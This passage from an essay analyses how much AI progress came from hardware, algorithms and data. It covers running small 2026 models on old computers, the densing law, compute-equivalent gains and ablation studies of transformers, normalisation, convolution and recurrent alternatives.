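These models write simple children's stories and can do little else, but a laptop from 1996 can use one to make up a story in mostly fluent English, at about one token every two seconds. But the training text came from much larger models. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li at Microsoft had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write millions of stories using only words a small child would know, and nobody could have obtained such a collection in 1996.

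Models with general knowledge are far too big for these machines. EXO Labs estimated that a Llama model with a billion parameters would take about 108 seconds to produce each token on the Pentium II, because the computer would have to keep reading parameters from its disk. The technology site KOCPC reported that a model with three billion parameters took 33 minutes to answer "What's a Pentium 4?" on a Pentium 4, a chip from the early 2000s.

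A computer from 2016 does much better. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes running Gemma 4, a Google model with about 25 billion parameters, at reading speed on a server with 128 GB of memory and no graphics chip. Gemma 4 uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for any one token, which helps because a processor can usually multiply numbers faster than memory can deliver them. The speed therefore depends mainly on how much data the machine must fetch for each token. Moravec's estimates in MIPS leave out this limit, although he did expect a machine to need about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS.

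### How far capable models can shrink

Old computers could run more of today's AI if capable models were smaller, and they have been shrinking quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with what they call capability density. They trained a series of reference models and worked out how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's test scores. Dividing that number by the model's actual number of parameters gives its density:

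density = parameters a reference model would need / actual parameters

A model with one billion parameters that performs like a reference model with four billion has a density of 4. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later Tsinghua University article, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, gives a figure of 3.5 months, based on 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. At that pace, the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports a similar trend among more than 5,000 models, with the size needed for one fixed score falling roughly tenfold in a year, but warns that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

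After two more years at this pace, a model with about 23 million parameters would match the ability of one with 2.7 billion. The smaller model would fit in the memory of the Pentium II, and a critic could then say that a home computer had already been powerful enough in 1998.

But only some abilities shrink this way. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. Across 100 open models, newer ones knew no more than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. A network has to store facts such as dates, whereas it can work out the answer to a sum, and earlier experiments suggest that it can store only about two to four bits per parameter. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly estimates that the best models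 with 13 billion parameters can score about 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends much more on knowledge.

A 1998 computer might one day run a program that reasons well but stores few facts. The program could look facts up on a CD-ROM, as people did at the time, so this limit is less of a problem for the critics' argument than it first appears.

### Running and training a small model of 2026

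The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a suitable example on 30 November 2026. Its *Introducing Olmicro* presents five open models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. That model was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026), and after further training on example solutions it scored 35% on the AIME for 2026. DeepSeek's far larger model scored less than half that on an earlier AIME before it was trained in reasoning.

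The requirements follow from those two numbers:

- Memory: 2.7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 5.4 GB, or 1.35 GB if each parameter is rounded to 4 bits
- Running: 2 × 2.7 billion = 5.4 × 10⁹ operations per token
- Training: 6 × 2.7 billion × 5.27 trillion tokens = 8.5 × 10²² operations

The table compares these with four machines. The figures for 1998 are Moravec's, except for the home computer's memory, which is taken from EXO Labs' Pentium II. The 2010 machines are a plausible desktop computer and Tianhe-1A, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The table assumes that each machine runs at full speed without pause, which none would.

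| Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Time per token | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer, 1998 | 5 × 10⁸ | 128 MB, too little | 11 seconds, if the model fitted | 5.4 million years |
| Leading supercomputer, 1998 | 10¹² | 1,000 GB | 0.005 seconds | 2,700 years |
| Desktop computer, 2010 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 8 GB | 0.1 seconds | 54,000 years |
| Tianhe-1A, 2010 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | ample | negligible | 1 year |

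The 1998 home computer has less than a tenth of the memory Olmicro needs, even with 4-bit parameters. Rounding the parameters more drastically narrows the gap. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) reports shrinking a model from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB by storing each parameter as little more than a plus or minus sign. The same method would shrink Olmicro to about 380 MB, which is still three times the computer's memory, and might well make its answers worse.

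A 1998 supercomputer could easily have run Olmicro, and by 2010 so could an ordinary desktop. For many years, then, the obstacle to running the model was missing software. But hardware was an obstacle to training it in 1998, when even the best supercomputer would have needed millennia. The training text was missing too. Google's first index, in 1998, covered 26 million web pages, which at 1,000 tokens a page is about 0.5% of Olmicro's training text.

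By 2010 the answer for training is less clear. Tianhe-1A could have trained Olmicro in a year at full speed, or more realistically in two or three years. No one would have devoted a machine like that to a single AI experiment for so long, but it was physically possible, so hardware alone doesn't explain why nobody had a model like Olmicro in the early 2010s. However, this estimate is for one training run by someone who already has the finished recipe, which nobody had at the time.

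### Why training needs so much more

Dividing the cost of training by the cost of one token shows why the two comparisons differ so much. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, the ratio is

6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*

Training Olmicro took as many operations as producing 15.8 trillion tokens, so a computer that produced one token a second would need 500,000 years to train it. Making a model smaller reduces the operations needed for training and for producing each token, but the ratio between them stays the same.

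Developers make small models good by training them on more data, which widens the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of training compute gets the best model from about 20 tokens per parameter. Ai2 trained Olmicro on about 1,950. In DeepMind's proportions, the same training compute would have suited a model with about 27 billion parameters, which is about ten times larger than Olmicro and would cost about ten times as much to run.

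Even this leaves out much of the computing behind many small models, because they learn from the output of large ones, which developers in 1998 or 2010 did not have. DeepSeek's smaller model scored about 73% on the AIME when it learned from solutions written by the company's main model, compared with 47% when it was trained by reinforcement learning. But learning from a larger model does not guarantee efficiency. Xiao and colleagues found that most of the compressed models they checked had a lower density than the originals.

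These calculations assume today's training methods, and a critic can answer that a better method would need far less computation. If a model like Olmicro could learn what it knows from a single pass through the 100 million words a child might hear (about 137 million tokens), training would take 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a supercomputer of 1998 could have finished in less than a month. Nobody knows of such a method, and it might need many more operations per word, since a child's brain has tens of thousands of times as many connections as Olmicro has parameters.

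## How much of AI's progress came from better algorithms?

Tianhe-1A could have trained a small model of 2026 only if someone had supplied the recipe, so AI needed progress in software as well as hardware. Researchers compare the two contributions by asking how much computing power a better method saves. They call the answer a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. If method A uses compute C, the gain from switching to method B is the number f(C) for which

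B with compute C / f(C) performs as well as A with compute C

Suppose A needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain test score and B needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The gain is 4, so switching to B has the same effect as using a computer four times as fast. The gain may be different at a higher score that takes more compute, so the formula uses f(C) instead of a fixed number. Most early estimates did not account for this possibility.

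Such measurements test a premise of the software bottleneck objection, that work on the program does not speed up in step with hardware.

### Factory planning, chess and search

In 2010 the US president's science advisers argued that algorithms had often improved faster than processors. Their example was a production-planning problem solved with linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within a set of limits. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. The advisers credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. By those figures, the 1988 program would still have needed 30 days on a 2003 computer. Kurzweil cited this benchmark against Allen and Greaves.

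Linear programming suits such comparisons because anyone can run an old program on a new machine. Gurobi, which sells planning software, describes one such test (2017) on a model with 1,584,000 variables. In 2002, the testers ran the first version of the program CPLEX, from 1988, on a Pentium 4.

But this is a single problem, and Katja Grace thought it "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". Her *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) gathered evidence on logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and machine learning. In many of these areas, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware had. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from faster computers. Grace warned that even these estimates of algorithmic progress were probably too high, because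 people tend to write up the history of problems where progress was fast.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers all 113 important types of problem found in 57 textbooks, rather than a selection of examples. Algorithms had improved little or not at all for almost half of these types, and far more than hardware for 14%.

Algorithms had improved faster than hardware for 18% of the types on problems with a thousand items, and for 43% on problems with a billion. A better algorithm often helps more on a bigger problem because the number of steps it needs grows more slowly. If a new method needs log₂ *n* steps where the old one needed *n*, it is twice as fast for 4 items, four times as fast for 16, and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. Sherry and Thompson studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so their figures do not cover neural networks.

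### Image recognition

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with a neural network now called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15%, against about 25% for its rivals. In an email that Grace quotes, LeCun said the team had used his own "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited their success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", the graphics chips that do many calculations in parallel.

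Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer networks only until each was as accurate as AlexNet and counted the operations this took. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. It learned from 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Over the same seven years, computing would have become 11 times cheaper under Moore's law, at one doubling every two years.

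AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and counting only those passes would reduce the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. With either figure, software for this task improved faster than hardware.

The compute that developers used grew much faster than either. According to Hernandez and Brown, it rose 300,000-fold in the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. They estimate that effective compute, the amount the old methods would have needed to do as well, rose 7.5 million-fold. That leaves a factor of 25 for better algorithms. Because the two factors multiply, people usually compare their logarithms, which add. The logarithm of 25 is 1.4 and that of 7.5 million is 6.9, so algorithms account for about 20% of the increase.

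Most of the other 80% came from spending more money on chips and running them longer. Moravec and Kurzweil had forecast what a computer of a given price could do, which does not predict how much developers will spend.

### Language models

Researchers can't easily repeat this measurement for language models, because nobody trained an enormous model with the methods of 2012. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics instead. They collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted them to a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

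loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and token count for more every year, as if later models were larger than they were. They then calculated how much extra compute would have lowered the loss as much as a year of better methods did.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so algorithms contributed about 42% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Another method of dividing the credit attributed between 5% and 40% to algorithms.

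Ho and colleagues called the figure of 22,000 a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000. They also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text, and they warned that some improvements might help only large models.

Parker Whitfill later pointed out another weakness in the formula. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but some are ahead of others. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho accepts that this criticism is potentially devastating. It could mean that methods improved at as little as a ninth of the estimated rate.

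### Taking a transformer apart

If methods really improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to find the improvements responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) using ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component of a system to measure what it contributed. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

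| Newer choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of the network | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters | SGD, a simpler method | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | Earlier schedules | less than 1.05 |

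Even these small gains overstate the total. Multiplying them all, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the two directly, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. They compare the ablations to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not fit together, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

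They then included estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested. These were a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The combined factor was about 76. Reaching 22,000 would require another factor of 290.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing factor may come from scale-dependent improvement, a better method whose advantage grows with the amount of computation used. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

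- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to keep up:

LSTM compute / transformer compute ∝ (transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ (transformer compute)^0.39

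Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the measurements, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

Newer transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at almost the same rate as a version with several older parts, so the small changes between them gave about the same benefit at every size tested.

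The other scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between data and model size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models. Under their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The difference matters little for small models but grows with compute. Developers could correct the imbalance by changing the number of parameters and training tokens, without writing a new program.

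Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Improvements assumed not to depend on scale | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

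The gains multiply to the total, apart from rounding. The transformer and the rebalancing together contribute 3.12 of the 3.53 orders of magnitude, or 88%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate could explain some of the difference.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2, and the LSTMs were even smaller. Epoch AI objects that the result depends on extending the LSTM curve across five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 6,930.

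LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The exact total is therefore very uncertain. The conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes mattered most is more reliable, because it held throughout this range of slopes.

That share may even be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the calculation gives mixture-of-experts models a fixed gain of 2. One other study estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² operations, and another estimates 20 at 10²⁰. They disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it keeps growing with compute, which suggests that another major improvement depends on scale.

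Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it would not improve at all, because the gain is fixed at a factor of 2. The developer has invented nothing new, so a steady rise in measured efficiency does not prove a steady supply of ideas.

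### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues could not measure the effect of better training text, because they trained and tested every network on the same collection. Yet better text may explain much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's best guess is that software improves tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes gains from training done after the initial training on text. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The designs of the two networks do not look different enough to explain such a gap.

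*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the improvement credited to algorithms. Developers used to train models on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models, often tailored to the tasks they want a model to perform.

Some of this gain appears only because researchers usually don't count the compute that went into the large models that small ones learn from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's ability using 3% of BERT's training compute.

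Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest drew on far more of the web, and its makers used a trained program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

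With 10¹⁹ operations of training, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the whole period and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined. Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well below the 44-fold improvement that multiplying the two gains would give.

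These models were small too, and the balance could differ in large ones. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model may learn more from a bigger, less selective collection. They also think many newer designs are valuable mainly because they let developers use more compute without training breaking down, which a test at a fixed, modest amount of compute cannot show. Their score came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, so it is a poor measure of skill in programming or advanced mathematics.

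Improvements in training data don't fit either side's view of software very well. Developers could filter web pages without a theory of the mind, and they could test a filter by training a model on the result. But people still had to design the filter and decide what to test, so faster chips alone were not enough.

Most of these estimates also leave out much of what developers do after training a model on text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first models trained to reason gained as much on some tests as they would have from about ten times more training compute. Too little data is public to estimate how quickly such training is improving.

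### Dividing the credit

When the gain from a better method varies with scale, the share of progress credited to it depends on whether it came before or after the increase in hardware. If the gain were the same at every scale, researchers could multiply the method's contribution by that of hardware and say how much each had added.

Suppose a new method with 1 unit of compute does as well as the old method with 5 units, and with 1,000 units does as well as the old method with 50,000. A developer who adopts the new method first and buys more computers later gets a 5-fold gain from software and a 10,000-fold gain from hardware. A developer who buys the computers first gets a 1,000-fold gain from hardware and a 50-fold gain from software. The total gain is 50,000-fold either way, but software's share of it on a logarithmic scale is 15% in the first case and 36% in the second. Neither share is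 more correct, because part of the gain requires both changes.

The transformer seems to be a case of this kind. Using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought puts the gain from software by 2025 at 21,400-fold, but at only 155-fold if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Most of the measured progress in software would therefore not have happened without more computing power. But developers who kept using the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match the models of 2023, unless they had found another design that scaled as well as the transformer.

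This undermines the software bottleneck objection's first premise, that human-level AI arrives on the later of two dates, one for hardware and one for the program. The transformer existed in 2017, but most of its advantage over the LSTM had yet to appear because nobody was training large enough models. A critic could have called that a shortage of hardware, and Moravec might have agreed. But if the larger computers that came later had run LSTMs, they would have produced much weaker models, and the shortage would have seemed to be in software.

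Scale-dependence also weakens the common assumption that software would keep improving at the same pace if AI training were capped. One proposed international agreement, which Forethought discusses, would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters also want to restrict research, because they expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall threefold every year, making the cap less effective. If most past gains depended on growing compute, the cap would itself slow software progress, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. This is less certain for gains from better data, which could keep improving models even if training compute stayed the same.

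## Were deep learning's key inventions necessary?

The transformer accounts for most of the measured gain over the LSTM, and a critic can take this as proof that AI had to wait for one clever idea. Whether it did depends on what would have happened without the transformer. Progress may have needed this exact invention, or only some invention that did the same job, of which there may have been several. It may also be that more computing power or more data would have worked instead.

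The difference matters for forecasting. If an invention was irreplaceable, progress depended on a single insight whose timing nobody could have predicted, as McCarthy thought. If several inventions would have worked, someone was likely to find one before long. If computing power could have substituted for the invention, the growth of computing power was a sensible basis for a forecast.

Researchers can test whether an invention was necessary by removing it from a network and seeing what has to replace it. If a network does equally well without the invention, then the invention was not strictly necessary. But the test doesn't recreate the conditions in which the invention appeared, because researchers now know things that nobody knew then.

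### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Until the mid-2000s, researchers struggled to train networks with many layers. Backpropagation passes corrections back from the output one layer at a time, and each layer multiplies them by some factor. If the factor is typically 0.5, a correction shrinks to about a thousandth after ten layers, so the early layers barely learn. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues got around this by training one layer at a time. Each layer learned to represent its input without being given correct answers, and its output became the next layer's input. Backpropagation then made only final adjustments to the whole network. Jürgen Schmidhuber credits this work with helping to revive interest in deep networks in his history of the field, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).

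Four years later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether such complications were needed. They trained five plain networks, with two to nine hidden layers, on a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, using ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, which ran it 40 times faster than a normal processor. They also distorted the training images slightly on every pass, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

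The best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits. The previous record was 39, set by a network that used layer-by-layer pretraining. The four-digit difference could be luck, but matching the record without pretraining shows that pretraining was unnecessary for this task. Training took 114.5 hours and would have taken more than six months on a processor 40 times slower. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports that groups of such networks later beat every earlier published method, including specialised ones.

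This is the clearest case of computing power replacing an invention, though it also relied on another idea, distorting the images, which was borrowed from earlier researchers and works because a slightly slanted 7 is still a 7. Pretraining looked most promising when training examples were scarce. It may have mattered most by persuading researchers to try deep networks again.

### Skip connections

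Adding still more layers brought new trouble. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers fitted even its own training images worse than one with 20. They solved the problem with skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers, *x*, to whatever the block computes from it, F(*x*):

output = *x* + F(*x*)

The block now only has to learn how to change its input. Corrections can also travel back through the *x* term without shrinking, even if little passes through F. Kaiming He and colleagues used this design, the residual network, to train a 152-layer network and win that year's ImageNet, the contest AlexNet had won in 2012.

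Researchers later learned to train deep networks without skip connections. In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues at Google trained plain networks with 10,000 layers by choosing starting parameters that kept signals at a steady size. In 2023, Bobby He and colleagues removed both skip connections and normalisation from transformers and found that they could still match standard ones, but only after about five times as many training steps.

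A fivefold saving is valuable, but developers increased their training compute by that much about every 14 months, based on an estimate Gundlach and colleagues use that it grew 4.1-fold a year. However, the replacement also required new ideas, because it relied on a mathematical theory of how signals travel through deep networks, much of which researchers worked out after 2015. Very deep networks seem to need some way of stopping signals from fading, and skip connections are the simplest of several.

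### Normalisation

Signals can also grow too large, especially when every block adds something to its input. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to keep them in range. It takes the values that a unit produces for a batch of training examples and rescales them:

new value = (old value − average of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

Developers could then make larger adjustments to the parameters without training breaking down, and the method soon became standard in image recognition.

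Brock and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, replaced normalisation with a limit on the size of each unit's correction relative to the size of the unit's parameters. Their method shrinks any correction that exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.01, for example, a unit whose parameters have a size of 10 can receive a correction of at most 0.1. Their largest network classified 86.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly, a record for networks trained on ImageNet alone. A smaller one matched the accuracy of a leading normalised network and trained 8.7 times faster.

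Brock's team controlled the signals in other ways, since their networks also rescaled the parameters and still had skip connections. Transformers normalise in a slightly different way, and in 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues found that they could replace this step with an S-shaped function that squashes extreme values. Their language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, did about as well as normalised ones. So normalisation has several substitutes, but each of them also keeps numbers in range.

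### Convolution

Convolution is much older. LeCun's digit reader of 1989 relied on it, as did AlexNet. A convolutional layer slides a small detector across an image and uses the same weights at every position. A detector that covers 3 × 3 pixels has nine weights however large the image is, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 image has about 50,000. Convolution assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

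In 2020 researchers at Google removed these assumptions with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and compares them with one another using attention, as a language model compares tokens. In 2021 another Google team introduced MLP-Mixer, which alternates between layers that combine information across patches and layers that process each patch separately. It uses neither convolution nor attention. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for early versions of both models and for the convolutional networks from Brock's team.

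| Network | Trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images) | Trained first on 300 million other images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Vision transformer | about 78% | 88.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | about 76% | 87.9% |

Extra data shrinks a gap of 8 to 10 points to about one. Part of the larger gap comes from differences in network size and training methods, since Hugo Touvron and colleagues soon got a vision transformer to about 82% on ImageNet alone. But *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found the same pattern when it compared the internal activity of networks with recordings from primate brains. Convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well even before training, and other designs caught up when they trained on more images.

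Convolution was not a handicap at large scale either. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained the 2021 convolutional networks on about four billion images. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers trained with a similar amount of computing.

Convolution is mainly a substitute for data and computing power. Without it, networks would have had to learn from examples what convolution builds into their design. In 2012, Hinton's team had about a million labelled images and two graphics cards, which would hardly have been enough for that, so convolution probably brought their success forward by several years.

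### Attention

The transformer's central invention was using attention alone to pass information between tokens. The alternative is a recurrent network, such as the LSTM, whose running memory has a fixed size. An LSTM must process tokens one at a time, so it makes poor use of parallel chips.

Newer recurrent designs avoid this with a simpler way of updating the memory. In its most basic form, the memory *h* after token *t* is

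h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t

Here a_t sets how much of the old memory to keep and b_t is what to add, and the network calculates both from the input without first needing the old memory. Two steps in a row give

h_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × h_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2)

which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore combine many steps into blocks and work on the blocks in parallel. An LSTM has no such shortcut, because what it keeps and adds depends on its own previous output. Mamba, RWKV and the main version of xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, all use more elaborate updates of this kind.

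By some measures these networks now equal or beat transformers. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared xLSTM with transformers in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, using 672 training runs of models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At every level of training compute, xLSTM predicted text better. Its calculations per token don't increase with the length of the text, so the same compute can train a larger model. The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and several employees of the company that develops xLSTM. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that their 2.9-billion-parameter model matched the best English results for its size, after training on far fewer tokens than its leading rivals.

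These models are much worse than transformers at finding exact details in a text. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs with 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The best Mamba-3 model averaged 57.6% on seven common language tests, against 55.4% for a transformer. But on one test of extracting information from documents, Mamba-3 scored 29.3% and the transformer 58.4%.

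### Exact recall

There is a mathematical reason for this weakness. A fixed memory can be in only so many different states, and if there are more possible texts than states, some texts must leave the memory in the same state. The network cannot then tell which one it read. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that when such a network tries to copy random texts,

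error rate > 1 − (number of memory states / number of possible texts)

A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits of information. A network with 1,400 bits of memory could copy fewer than one in a thousand such strings. A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps a record of every token, so its memory grows with the text.

Real recurrent networks usually have enough memory for short texts, but they also have trouble learning to copy them. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent design. An LSTM never learned the task. They also gave models already trained on ordinary text a phone book and asked them to look up a number in it. Mamba did much worse than transformers of similar size, although it was better at predicting text. This is a reason for caution about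 the xLSTM comparison, which measured only how well the models predicted text.

Many developers now combine the two designs. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) lists Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Hunyuan-TurboS as examples. Such hybrids use full attention in some layers and a mechanism that needs less compute in the rest. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that the full-attention layers are kept to preserve retrieval from long texts.

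The best-controlled large comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), which replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a transformer of about 7 billion parameters with recurrent ones and changed little else. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. In small-scale tests of recalling a single bit from a list of 128, a purely recurrent network was right only 68% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The transformer was nearly always right, but it lost track of a value over a long series of changes, while the hybrid could do both tasks.

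Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller versions of each design and fitted their results to a formula like the one Ho and colleagues used, in which a term B/D^β gives the loss due to limited training data. With β fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To make this term equally small, the transformer therefore needs

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens. They found no clear difference in the exponents, so the hybrid's advantage should grow much more slowly with scale than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did.

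Attention is therefore unnecessary for predicting text well, but exact recall from a long text needs a memory that grows with the text. That memory might not have to be inside the network. Simran Arora and colleagues found in 2024 that recurrent models recalled more when the text appeared twice in their input. A model with a search tool could also look up a detail again.

### How much do smaller changes matter?

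Researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to the transformer, and most of those tested under equal conditions make little difference. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in the same code. They started from a transformer with 223 million parameters and kept either the number of parameters or the number of operations roughly constant. They tested each version on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation.

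Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually minor adjustments, made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in the same codebase. This last pattern suggests that some published gains depend on implementation details. The inventors of 12 techniques had a chance to check the new versions, and all six who replied said that theirs was correct.

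Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, testing 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two clearly improved the average score on 12 tests, both by less than one percentage point, and training with one of them repeatedly broke down at 3 billion parameters. None of the four changes to skip connections helped, and three did harm. One change to how attention weights tokens made text prediction only 2.4% worse but cut test scores by 16 points, so some details of the design matter a great deal.

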